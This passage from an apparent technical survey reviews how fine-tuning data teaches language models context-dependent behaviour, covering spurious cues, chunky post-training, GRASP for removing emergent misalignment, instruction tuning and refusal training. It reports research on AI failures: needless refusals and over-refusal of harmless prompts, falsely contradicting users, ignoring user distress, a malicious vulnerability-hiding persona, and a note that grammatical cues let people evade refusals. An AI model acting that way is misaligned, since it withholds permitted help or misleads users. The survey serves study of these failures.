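Matched pairs are an efficient way to fill empty cells because the two requests differ only in the intended cue. Researchers often make them by editing an existing example just enough to change its correct answer. Training data that includes both versions is called counterfactually augmented data, and a set of edited examples used for testing is called a contrast set. An ordinary test set usually has the same accidental correlations as the training data, so a model can score well on it by using a shortcut that a contrast set would expose.

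*CORE* (2022), which introduces a method for generating such edits, cites several studies in which counterfactual data made models more robust to unfamiliar inputs. But the results depend on what the edits change. Joshi and He (2021) showed in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on pairs that vary only some of the valid cues can leave a model worse than training without pairs.

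The formula with two cues also explains this result. Suppose a model should give simpler explanations to children, and children in the training data can be identified by two cues, a young age and a mention of a teacher. Both cues are valid evidence, and suppose both register equally strongly in the model. If they always occur together in training, each contributes 2 units to the logit. When a child mentions a teacher but no age, the logit is then 2 − 2 = 0, and the model gives a simple explanation half the time.

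Now the developer adds matched pairs in which only the age changes, such as "I'm 8 and my teacher asked us why tides happen" and the same sentence with the age 38. The pairs are labeled correctly, since adults take classes too. But both versions mention a teacher, so the model learns to ignore teachers, and the age now contributes all 4 units. For the child who mentions only a teacher, the logit falls to −4, and the rate of simple explanations drops from 50% to 1.8%.

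The same arithmetic that removed an accidental cue in the casual-style example removes a useful one here. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the pairs alone, so they have to know which features are valid evidence and vary all of them. Joshi and He found that incomplete edits also occur in real datasets, and suggest that annotators looking for the smallest change may rely on a few simple patterns. *CORE* tries to avoid this by retrieving naturally occurring text related to each example and having GPT-3, an early large language model, write varied edits based on it.

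Matched pairs therefore work best alongside varied, ordinary examples of each context. Like matched pairs, near-miss examples for triggers have to cover every distinction the condition depends on.

### Accidental cues in fine-tuned language models

A chat model's input contains many more possible cues than a photograph of a bird. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate the grammatical structure of a question with a subject area, and become less accurate when the same structure appears in a question about a different area. People can also use this association to get around refusals. The study measured the same drop in accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 4, but could not confirm that their training data contained the correlation, so it is less certain that the correlation explains the drop in those models.

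Accidental cues can also appear in the answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such cues in training data for questions about documents, arithmetic problems and instructions with constraints. In one dataset, the better answer contained an irrelevant date and the worse answer didn't. The cue appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training.

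More examples with the cue often reduced accuracy, but some models improved slightly. The largest drop on document questions occurred when the preferred answer was always "no answer". With several of the other cues, supervised fine-tuning reached about 40% to 48% accuracy on these questions, compared with 30% to 34% for preference training. Preference training was more accurate in arithmetic. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that preference training overemphasizes whatever pattern best separates the better answers from the worse ones, while supervised fine-tuning has to match the whole answer. If so, response contrast can make an accidental cue more influential when the cue distinguishes the two answers as well as correctness does. The comparison doesn't show how much harm the 10% datasets did, because the study had no condition without the cue.

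### Chunky post-training

Murray and colleagues think that accidental cues arise naturally from how developers assemble post-training data. Each dataset, or chunk, teaches one kind of behavior, and its prompts tend to share phrasing and formatting that are rare in the other chunks. A chunk therefore fills one cell of the table and often leaves the neighboring cells almost empty. The researchers call this chunky post-training and built two tools to study it.

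The first, SURF, searches for failures in a model. It needs only a written description of the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and access to the model's answers. The search uses a list of prompt features, such as "The query is in Russian", drawn from the training data of Tülu 3. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts that combine up to five features each. The target model answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and gives each feature a the weight

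w(a) = Σ sⱼ,

where sⱼ is the score of prompt j and the sum runs over the kept prompts that contain the feature. Features with higher weights appear more often in the next round, so the search concentrates on combinations that produce failures.

The table shows the percentage of 75 final prompts that produced the failure, for Tülu 3 and for frontier models of the time. "Ignored needs" means focusing on a task and overlooking something more important, such as the user's distress.

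| Model | False rebuttal | Needless refusal | Ignored needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52 | 100 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 100 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 100 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 13 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13 | 100 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

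SURF deliberately looks for bad cases, so these values are not failure rates in ordinary use. A value of 100 means the search could fill its list with failures, not that the model refuses everything. Still, the failures were fairly stable when Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. Apart from unneeded math, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only a little.

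Small changes in wording could still matter a great deal in individual cases. Haiku 4.5 answered "No" every time to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" It also answered "No" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers tried dozens of versions, 20 times each, and found no clear pattern. The model could evidently do the sum, since it often gave the correct total right after answering "No." Some feature of the question seems to have triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

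### Tracing failures to the training data

The other tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause of a failure, so it needs access to that data. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. Given a failure, TURF identifies the features of the answer that make it wrong, finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data, and counts which prompt features occurred with them. The likely trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

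For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. TURF traced this to coding datasets with unusually elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. The data contains many formal requests for code and few formal requests for anything else.

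LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, had a more harmful effect. It appears in 23% of the prompts in one math dataset, but in only 0.07% of those in the other math sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use SymPy, a Python library for symbolic math. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to invent SymPy's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another math dataset without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. The habit persisted even though the model's final stage of training had rewarded correct answers to math problems.

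In a third case, about 220 of the 940,000 training prompts taught Tülu 3 that its maker is Ai2, a research institute. The model then sometimes claimed that Ai2 had also made other companies' language models. The training data had hardly any questions about who made other models, so little in it taught the model to answer "Ai2" only when asked about itself.

The layout of a prompt also affected how much Tülu 3 reasoned. Its training data include tasks in which the model extracts facts from a passage and answers in a word or two. When the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2-7B, a similar model with different training data, hardly changed, so the layout itself probably did not make the questions harder.

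Neither larger models nor further training reliably removed the reliance on these cues. Versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same supervised data, all learned the correlations that Murray and colleagues measured, though the smallest did so most consistently. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these correlations and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict.

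### Removing examples or adding the missing ones

TURF finds correlations, which don't prove that particular examples caused a failure. For that, Murray and colleagues changed the training data and trained new models. Their main experiment was the one on false denials of inventions, for which the original data looked like this:

| | "When did X invent Y?" | Other wording |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | About 250 rebuttals | Thousands of other prompts that call for pushing back |
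| True claim | Almost no examples | Ordinary answers |

When almost none of the claims in this wording are true, "contradict the user" and "contradict the user if the claim is false" fit the examples equally well. The wording is probably also easier to detect than a false claim about history.

Removing rebuttals and adding true claims with correct answers both reduced the false denials, and the model still rejected most false claims. Removing rebuttals did little visible harm here, perhaps because the model could already recognize false claims. A developer can't count on that when the examples teach something new, so adding the missing kind of example is safer than removing existing ones.

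Other training examples also contributed. The 250 questions belonged to a larger dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users in many situations. When the researchers removed the whole dataset, the model's general tendency to contradict users weakened. A developer who balances one form of question may therefore still see false rebuttals caused by examples with other wording.

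A second experiment examined a phrase that Tülu 3 often used to end its solutions to two-part math problems, "I hope it is correct." More than 100,000 training examples fit this pattern, and 93% of the prompts with two numbered parts had an answer with the phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase from all the examples, the model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, and no feature of the prompt separated the two kinds, how often the model used it depended on the mixture.

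In the invention experiment, the added examples differed from the rebuttals in whether the claim was true, so the model could learn when to use each response. But the math experiment paired the same kind of problem with both endings, so the model could learn only how often to use the phrase. Before adding counterexamples, a developer should therefore check that something in the input indicates which response is right. Otherwise the additions will make the behavior rarer even where it is wanted.

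Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same phrase independently. They searched Tülu 3's data for correlations between prompt features and answer features, without deciding in advance what to look for. When they tested the model, it also used the phrase in answers to coding questions, especially when a question had several parts and mentioned a character. The model had evidently learned these features as cues, and didn't need a math problem to produce the phrase. A developer can run such a search before training, whereas TURF starts from a failure.

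Another accidental cue may be the absence of earlier conversation. When Murray and colleagues placed other exchanges before the invention questions, the model rejected fewer true claims, even when those exchanges were rebuttals. They suggest that the model had learned the pattern for short questions with nothing before them, and that the added text made the input less like those questions. Anthropic's published system prompts also made failures in Claude models much rarer, though these prompts describe the desired behavior in detail as well as adding text. A test that uses only long conversations or a detailed system prompt could therefore miss a failure that is common when a user asks a single short question.

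### When the missing examples are unavailable

Sometimes a developer can't fill the empty cells, because the unintended trait is unknown or occurs in every available example. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRASP for such cases. The paper describes emergent misalignment as one such case. Every example of insecure code contains both a coding task and the character of someone who hides vulnerabilities, so training on them teaches both.

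The developer first fine-tunes the model normally and examines how the weights have changed. In each layer, the change is a matrix, and the method finds its largest single component, u·vᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. It then discards the fine-tuned model and trains again from the start, replacing each gradient g for that layer with

g − ⟨g, u·vᵀ⟩ u·vᵀ,

where the angle brackets measure how much of the gradient lies along the component. This prevents training from changing the model in that direction, but leaves whatever the original model already had there.

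The method assumes that the largest component represents the unintended trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this is approximately true if the trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task involves many different subskills, and the original model assigns much lower probability to the trait than to the task. These conditions are plausible for a malicious character in a model trained to be helpful, but less so for a casual writing style, to which a chat model would already assign a fairly high probability.

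In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. It reduced misalignment about fivefold in a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice. Fine-tuning a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts moved its answers on unrelated political topics to the right, and GRASP reduced that shift by more than half.

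If the conditions don't hold, the proof gives no guarantee, but the procedure still blocks the largest component, which may be part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the components before deciding whether to remove them. GRASP also suppresses a trait in all contexts. It could help a developer who never wants a malicious character, but it can't teach a model to be playful under one persona and plain under the others.

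## How instruction tuning teaches models to use the context

Following instructions is the broadest context-conditional behavior that developers train. The instruction is the context, so the model should write a recipe when the user asks for a recipe and a poem when the user asks for a poem. Developers normally train this with instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many different instructions, each with its own kind of answer. But in 2024, researchers obtained much of the same ability from training data with no instructions, or with only one kind. This was unexpected because fine-tuned behaviors spread easily to other contexts when the data contain no contrast.

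### Training on answers alone

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, started from LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with carefully chosen answers. They replaced every request with an empty string and trained only on the answers, which they call response tuning. The loss was

L = −E[log p(y | empty request)].

Because nothing in this formula connects an answer to a request, a model could learn from the data what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request.

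The researchers then gave the models new requests and had a language model compare their answers with those of a fully instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Equally good models would each win 50% of the comparisons. Llama-2-7B won 2.4% before any tuning and 43.3% after response tuning. OLMo-7B, another open model, won 4.7% before and 43.7% after. Some LIMA answers begin by restating the request, which might have helped. But fewer than 10% do, and OLMo still won 43.3% after the researchers removed most of the restatements.

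If response tuning didn't teach the models to match answers to requests, the base models must have been able to do it already. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by drawing two random pairs of request and answer, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and checking whether

p(y | x) > p(y′ | x),

that is, whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than an answer to some other request. A model that ignored requests would pass half the time. The base Llama model passed 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The OLMo figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning therefore did not improve the matching, although it greatly improved the answers that the models actually wrote.

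A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model receives "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and continues with a recipe 0.02% of the time, with an answer to some other question 0.0001% of the time, and otherwise with text that isn't an answer, such as a list of further requests. It ranks the recipe far above the other answers but almost never writes it. Now suppose response tuning makes everything that reads like an answer 100,000 times as likely relative to other text:

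p′(y | x) ∝ b(y) · p(y | x),

where b(y) is 100,000 for answers and 1 for anything else. The recipe's probability rises to about 95%, and that of the other answers only to 0.5%. The factor b never depends on the request, so the base model supplies all of the matching.

Hewitt and colleagues also built a model of almost exactly this form. They used three handwritten rules to adjust Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities, without further training. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the answer, penalized repeated words, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The resulting model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model. Many of its answers were poor, but none of the rules used the request, so any ability to answer it came from pretraining.

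Full instruction tuning still won more often than response tuning, so the requests contribute something, but much less than one would expect from the loss function alone.

### Training on one kind of request

Response tuning still shows the model a wide range of good answers. In another set of experiments, Hewitt and colleagues removed that variety too by training on a single task. The table gives the win rates against the instruction-tuned models.

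| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Math word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems with given titles could afterward explain in ordinary prose how the US states got their names. Its win rate was well below that of response tuning, so variety in the answers matters. But the model mostly kept its poem-writing to the context it was trained in, even though no training example showed any other behavior. By contrast, the goblin metaphors in Zhao and colleagues' experiments spread to almost every context after training under a helpful-assistant prompt.

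The difference may be that "Write a poem called X" already makes a poem likely, so training on the poem does little to make poems more likely everywhere. Placing a sentence about medical textbooks before medical documents has the same effect. A question about tides doesn't make a goblin more likely, so training on an answer that mentions one may make goblins more likely everywhere.

The habits that leaked into unrelated answers fit this explanation. The math answers all ended with four hash marks and a number, which the problems never asked for, and the model trained on them often ended other answers the same way. The recipes all began with a hyphen-bulleted list, and the model trained on them began its answer about state names with a hyphen. The model trained on math used much more of the math format when a request closely resembled the math problems, so the rest of the trained style depended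 on the kind of request.

The exception was the model trained on chess games, which answered nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all the games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the start of an answer extremely predictable. Based on the whole table, they advise developers to give a model fine-tuned for one task the same safety tests as a general chatbot, because it may behave like one on other requests.

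### When the model starts without the mapping

To find out how much variety a model needs when it can't draw on pretraining, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch to edit strings of letters. The instruction is a rewriting rule. The rule "iss → art" means that the model should replace the first "iss" in the input with "art" and copy everything else:

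mississippi → martissippi

If the input is "canada", which doesn't contain "iss", the correct output is "canada". The model therefore has to read the rule, search the input for the left-hand side, and make the replacement only if it finds a match.

The researchers kept the training set at one million examples, varied the number of distinct rules, and tested the models on rules absent from training. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each training rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The ability appeared abruptly at roughly 400 to 500 rules.

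A model trained on only a few rules can fit the data by learning a separate editing routine for each and using the rule as a label to select the routine. As the number of rules grows, learning one general procedure that reads the rule becomes easier. This probably explains the threshold, though the researchers offer no theory of it.

They also varied the share of off-context examples, in which the rule did not apply and the model should leave the input unchanged. Varying this share between 10% and 50% hardly affected how many rules the model needed. Models trained on too few rules returned every input unchanged, so they were always right when a new rule did not apply and wrong when it did. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately for these two cases, as with matched and off-context rates.

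The variety of the rules mattered as well as their number. In one experiment, the strings in the rules had repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), a repeated pattern ("abcabc"), or a mirrored pattern. Models trained on only one of these structures scored zero on rules with looser structure. Models trained on a mixture of all three could apply less restricted rules if the training set contained more than about 500 rules. Uneven data was a problem mainly near the threshold. When a few of 1,000 rules accounted for most examples, accuracy on new rules fell sharply, because many of the other rules barely appeared. With 10,000 rules or more, the same imbalance did little harm.

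### How pretraining changes the requirement

Hewitt's models needed no variety among instructions and Zhang, Wang and Charton's needed hundreds of rules, but the models had different things to learn. Llama-2-7B's pretraining data included an enormous number of questions followed by answers, so fine-tuning only had to make it produce the answers. The small transformers had no pretraining, so the training set had to teach them what a rule was.

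One of Zhang, Wang and Charton's experiments supports this explanation particularly well because it used Llama-2-7B, the same base model. Pretraining had already taught it simple replacement, so they made the task harder. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters through the alphabet, so that a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". In 40% of the 40,000 training examples, the word to be replaced was absent. With few distinct instructions, the model solved only the cases that required no change. With more, it learned to replace and encrypt new words. So a pretrained model can still need varied instructions to learn an unfamiliar operation.

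*ONLY-IF* (2024), a longer paper by the same researchers, found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B. The instruction was an algebraic identity, such as

a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b),

and the model had to find the part of a long expression that matched the left-hand side and rewrite it. With 50,000 training examples in every case, models trained on more identities were better at applying new ones, although they saw fewer examples of each.

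A developer can adapt the response-ranking test to estimate which situation they are in. Let A be a playful answer to some question and B a plain one, c the playful persona and c′ the default context. The quantity

D = [log p(A | c) − log p(B | c)] − [log p(A | c′) − log p(B | c′)]

measures how much more the persona favors the playful answer than the default context does. Subtracting the default context cancels anything that makes one answer more likely everywhere, such as its length. If D is clearly positive for most questions before fine-tuning, the model already connects the persona with the behavior, and training mainly has to strengthen that connection. For a meaningless session number, D should be close to zero, and the developer should expect to need off-context examples or a penalty. D doesn't measure leakage, so the developer still has to test the trained model.

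Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly including instruction data in pretraining, which would make their findings less surprising. They could not rule this out for Llama 2, but they got similar results with a version of OLMo whose developers had not deliberately included any. Current base models are pretrained on much more instruction-like text, so they should need even less tuning to follow ordinary instructions. Their success would therefore be weaker evidence that ordinary text is enough to teach instruction following.

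Most of the models in the string experiments had no pretraining, so changes in pretraining affect those results less. The threshold of several hundred rules comes from one task and very small models, so it can't be used as the number of rules that fine-tuning requires. The need for variety is more likely to carry over, especially for conditions a developer has invented, such as an internal company code. More pretraining on public text won't teach a model what such a code means.

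### Models that learn the output format

Good scores on new tasks can also give a false impression that a model uses its instructions. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained T5-large (770 million parameters) on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each input contained a definition of the task and a few worked examples. In one version of the training and test data, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to the list of permitted answers and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. The model trained and tested on this version did almost as well as with the full definitions.

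Most of the model's early improvement could have come from learning to give answers in the right form. After training on one example per task, the share of its classification answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random gives 42.6% accuracy. With 200 examples per task, the model's accuracy reached 52%, so it did eventually learn more than the format.

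In another version, the worked examples in the training inputs had wrong answers. This made almost no difference when the model trained on 50 or fewer inputs per task. But each experiment altered only the definitions or only the worked examples, so a model without a proper definition could still infer the task from the examples, and a model with bad examples could still use the definition. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model didn't need either source than that it couldn't use them.

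Later models did use the definitions in some cases. Alpaca-7B, trained on 52,000 varied instructions, scored 44.4 on writing tasks with the full definitions and 34.8 with the stripped ones. On classification tasks, stripping the definitions lowered its score by only about 3 points. Kung and Peng did not test whether the variety of Alpaca's training caused this, but one would expect it from the string experiments.

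*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) measured how much the performance of Qwen3 models varied across ten paraphrases of an instruction, before and after fine-tuning on a single task. Fine-tuning reduced the variation in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning with one wording of the instruction reduced it by 31%, while another wording raised it by 50%. Lower variation could be an improvement, but a model that performed the trained task whatever the instruction asked for would also have low variation. Giving the model the same input with an instruction for a different task would help show whether it still follows the instruction.

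### Teaching a model when to use its examples

Besides instructions, a prompt may supply information, such as a document or some solved examples, and whether the model should use this information depends on its relevance. For example, users of a translation system may submit corrected translations over time. When a new sentence resembles a corrected one, the system should put the correction in the prompt and the model should use it. Otherwise, the model should rely on what it learned in training.

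*Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to teach this switch. Ordinary fine-tuning on single examples tends to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, so developers often include a few examples in each training input. They usually pick these at random or by similarity to the sentence the model has to translate. Malu and colleagues argue that both methods teach the model the wrong condition for switching.

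Their theoretical model makes the reason clear. In a simplified version, the model combines its own answer m with the answers yᵢ of the supplied examples:

answer = (m + Σ sᵢyᵢ) / (1 + Σ sᵢ), with sᵢ = exp(u·simᵢ + v).

Here simᵢ is the similarity of example i to the new input, u determines how much similarity matters, and v determines how much the model relies on examples in general. The table shows the weight on the model's own answer for three settings, with five supplied examples whose similarity is either 0 or 1.

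| Learned rule | u | v | Own answer's weight, unrelated examples | Own answer's weight, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the examples | 0 | −10 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Always copy | 0 | 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Copy if similar | 20 | −10 | 99.98% | under 0.01% |

If every training input comes with unrelated examples, a model can fit the data equally well by always ignoring the examples or by copying them only when they are similar to the input. If the examples are always similar, copying them every time fits as well as copying them only when they are similar. The training data must include both kinds of input to rule out always ignoring the examples and always copying them.

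The researchers' full model can still average the answers of all five supplied examples when their combined similarity to the query is high. This works when all five are similar to the query but fails when only one is, because 80% of the average then comes from irrelevant examples. Training therefore also needs inputs in which one relevant example appears among unrelated ones. But if every input contained exactly one relevant example, the model could learn to copy the closest example even when it isn't close.

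Malu and colleagues applied this by giving half of the training inputs random examples, a quarter similar examples, and a quarter one similar example among random ones. Because a dataset may contain nothing very close to a given sentence, they also added a paraphrase of the sentence, with its translation, to the examples in 10% of the inputs. With 50,000 training inputs, this required only 5,000 paraphrases.

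The researchers tested the recipe on translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, which gave 32 combinations of model, language and text. They also tested it on database queries and other tasks. The recipe generally improved on ordinary fine-tuning whether or not the supplied examples were similar to the input, whereas each of the usual methods did worse than ordinary fine-tuning either with similar examples or with dissimilar ones. The recipe uses a 10% share of paraphrases and a 50% share of inputs with at least one similar example, but varying either share between 10% and 50% changed accuracy little.

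The copying could be blatant. A model trained only with similar examples was asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian. Its prompt contained a translation of "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", and the model repeated the lactose sentence instead. Another model, asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into Tamil, copied a Tamil sentence about a prison in Iraq. The one shared word, "Iraq", may have been enough to cause this.

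In follow-up experiments, models trained without paraphrases made less use of very similar examples, and those trained without naturally similar examples did worse at intermediate levels of similarity. Adding a paraphrase to every input also failed, because the model could then always copy a good translation instead of improving its own. So the benefit came from the contrast between inputs with and without relevant examples.

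The evidence for contrast within a single prompt is weaker. A mixture of prompts with random examples and prompts with similar ones, without paraphrases, did as well as the full recipe except when an example was very similar to the new input. That difference disappeared when the researchers removed the paraphrases from the full recipe. They suggest that the mixture already contains some contrast within prompts, because real "similar" examples vary in how similar they are. A developer could reasonably start with the mixture, add paraphrases if very similar examples will be common in use, and then test prompts that contain only one relevant example. The study used short inputs and at most five examples per prompt, so it doesn't show what happens with long documents.

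### How tuning can weaken the use of supplied text

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at using its prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open models, with up to 27 billion parameters, before and after their developers instruction-tuned them. The models had to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most made more errors after tuning, but only when the researchers used the chat template. Llama-2-13B-Chat retrieved 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

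The model had therefore kept the ability but had learned to use it less when the template was present. Wang and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The models gave less attention to text once the template marked it as the user's. When the researchers artificially increased attention to the user's text, Llama-2-13B-Chat's score rose to 93.8%, recovering less than half of the loss. The same change slightly reduced its score on questions that required arithmetic with facts from a passage, so attention is at most part of the explanation.

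They think the habit of ignoring supplied text comes from training examples that the model can answer from memory. If a user supplies an article about Paris and asks for the capital of France, a model that ignores the article still gets the answer right. The public datasets they examined contained plenty of supplied text, but the right answer rarely depended on it, so the data had little contrast between using the text and ignoring it.

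Whether an example requires the text also depends on what the model already knows, so the prompt alone may not reveal it. To add the missing cue, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a model normally and measured its attention to the user's text as it produced each training answer. They appended a special token to requests where attention was high, then trained a new model on the marked data. At test time, adding the token made the model rely more on the supplied text. This improved results for three base models on tasks that depended on the text, while performance on general requests stayed similar. However, the developer or the application now has to decide when to add the token, which is part of the decision the model was supposed to learn.

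The loss is easy to overlook because other abilities improve at the same time. In *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2025), Goyal, Baek and colleagues found that models' reliance on supplied text first rose during instruction tuning and then fell, especially where the text contradicted the models' stored knowledge. The decline began early in training, while scores on standard benchmarks kept rising. A simple retrieval test may also be too easy to detect the loss in current models. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 retrieved everything from texts shorter than 4,000 tokens, yet their attention to the user's text still dropped when the template was present.

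Training only on examples that require the supplied text can make a model worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on the first LLaMA, this way. The model became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. Its answers also became shorter, but the scores fell considerably even among answers of similar length. Mixing in ordinary requests is the obvious precaution.

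### Which texts a model learns to trust

Training stages differ in how they affect a model's use of supplied text. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, followed Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They measured how well properties of a text, such as its length, predicted whether the model would answer correctly from it, with 0.5 meaning no predictive power.

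During supervised fine-tuning, models increasingly succeeded with texts that were short and fluent and shared many words with the question. In the model trained for the study, overall accuracy did not improve alongside this change. Shared words are often a sign of relevance, but relying on them is a shortcut that can fail when an irrelevant passage repeats the question's words or a relevant one uses different words.

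Preference training returned these tendencies to about their original level in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but strengthened the preference for shared words in an 8-billion-parameter one. In the larger model's preference data, word overlap averaged 0.192 on the preferred side and 0.161 on the rejected side, while the gap in the smaller model's data was only 0.008. This difference in data plausibly explains the different results, but the evidence comes largely from two models that also differ in size, and the pattern was less consistent when the task was to verify claims. Wangsajaya and colleagues recommend preference pairs whose two sides match in properties such as word overlap.

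Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested whether a model follows a passage or its memory when the two conflict. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passages that contradicted 1,089 facts it knew. Among responses that gave either the passage's answer or the remembered one, they measured how often the model followed the passage. They then tried nine ways of training it.

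| Training | Followed the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| Supervised, no contradictions | 58.3% |
| Supervised, 78% contradictions | 62.0% |
| Preference pairs | 64.6% |
| Five kinds of reinforcement learning | 56.3–59.5% |

When a passage agrees with the model's memory, both give the same answer, so these examples give the model little reason to prefer the passage. The supervised data that included contradictions removed that ambiguity and had a larger effect. On new questions of the same type as the preference data, preference training raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. The recipes differ in data and length as well as method, so the table doesn't establish that preference training is better in general. Most of the reinforcement learning runs also didn't reward following the passage over memory.

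Before training, the researchers computed the average difference between the model's hidden states when it followed a passage and when it followed its memory. Adding this difference to the untrained model's activations reproduced 35% of the gain from preference training without serious side effects. Subtracting it from the trained models removed most of their gains, but also made them give neither answer more often. Of the 336 attention components, the eight that mattered most for choosing between the passage and memory were nearly the same before and after training.

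The model therefore already had a mechanism for choosing between the passage and its memory, and training mainly shifted the choice toward the passage. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so this mechanism may not have come from pretraining. A developer who wants the model to reject irrelevant or unreliable passages would have to add examples where the passage is the wrong source, just as Malu and colleagues needed prompts with unrelated examples to prevent blind copying.

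## Refusals, preference pairs and rewards that depend on context

Refusal is the conditional behavior chat model developers have the most experience with. A model should refuse to plan a burglary but should explain how to open one's own filing cabinet after losing the key. The right response depends on whether the request is harmful, and harmful requests share most of their other features with harmless ones. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they look harmful.

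### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Early open chat models refused too rarely. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions, and 44 of its 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. They then added 100 to 2,000 examples that paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer, usually a refusal. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially, with little change in general abilities.

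With 2,000 such examples, however, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The training data had ten times as many ordinary instructions as refusals, so the model saw plenty of examples where it should comply. But presumably few of those instructions mentioned shooting or killing. Refusing any request with alarming words would then fit the data almost as well as refusing only harmful requests.

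The learned condition was also too narrow, because it included the grammatical form of the request. Models that had learned to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one, more often than models trained on instructions did.

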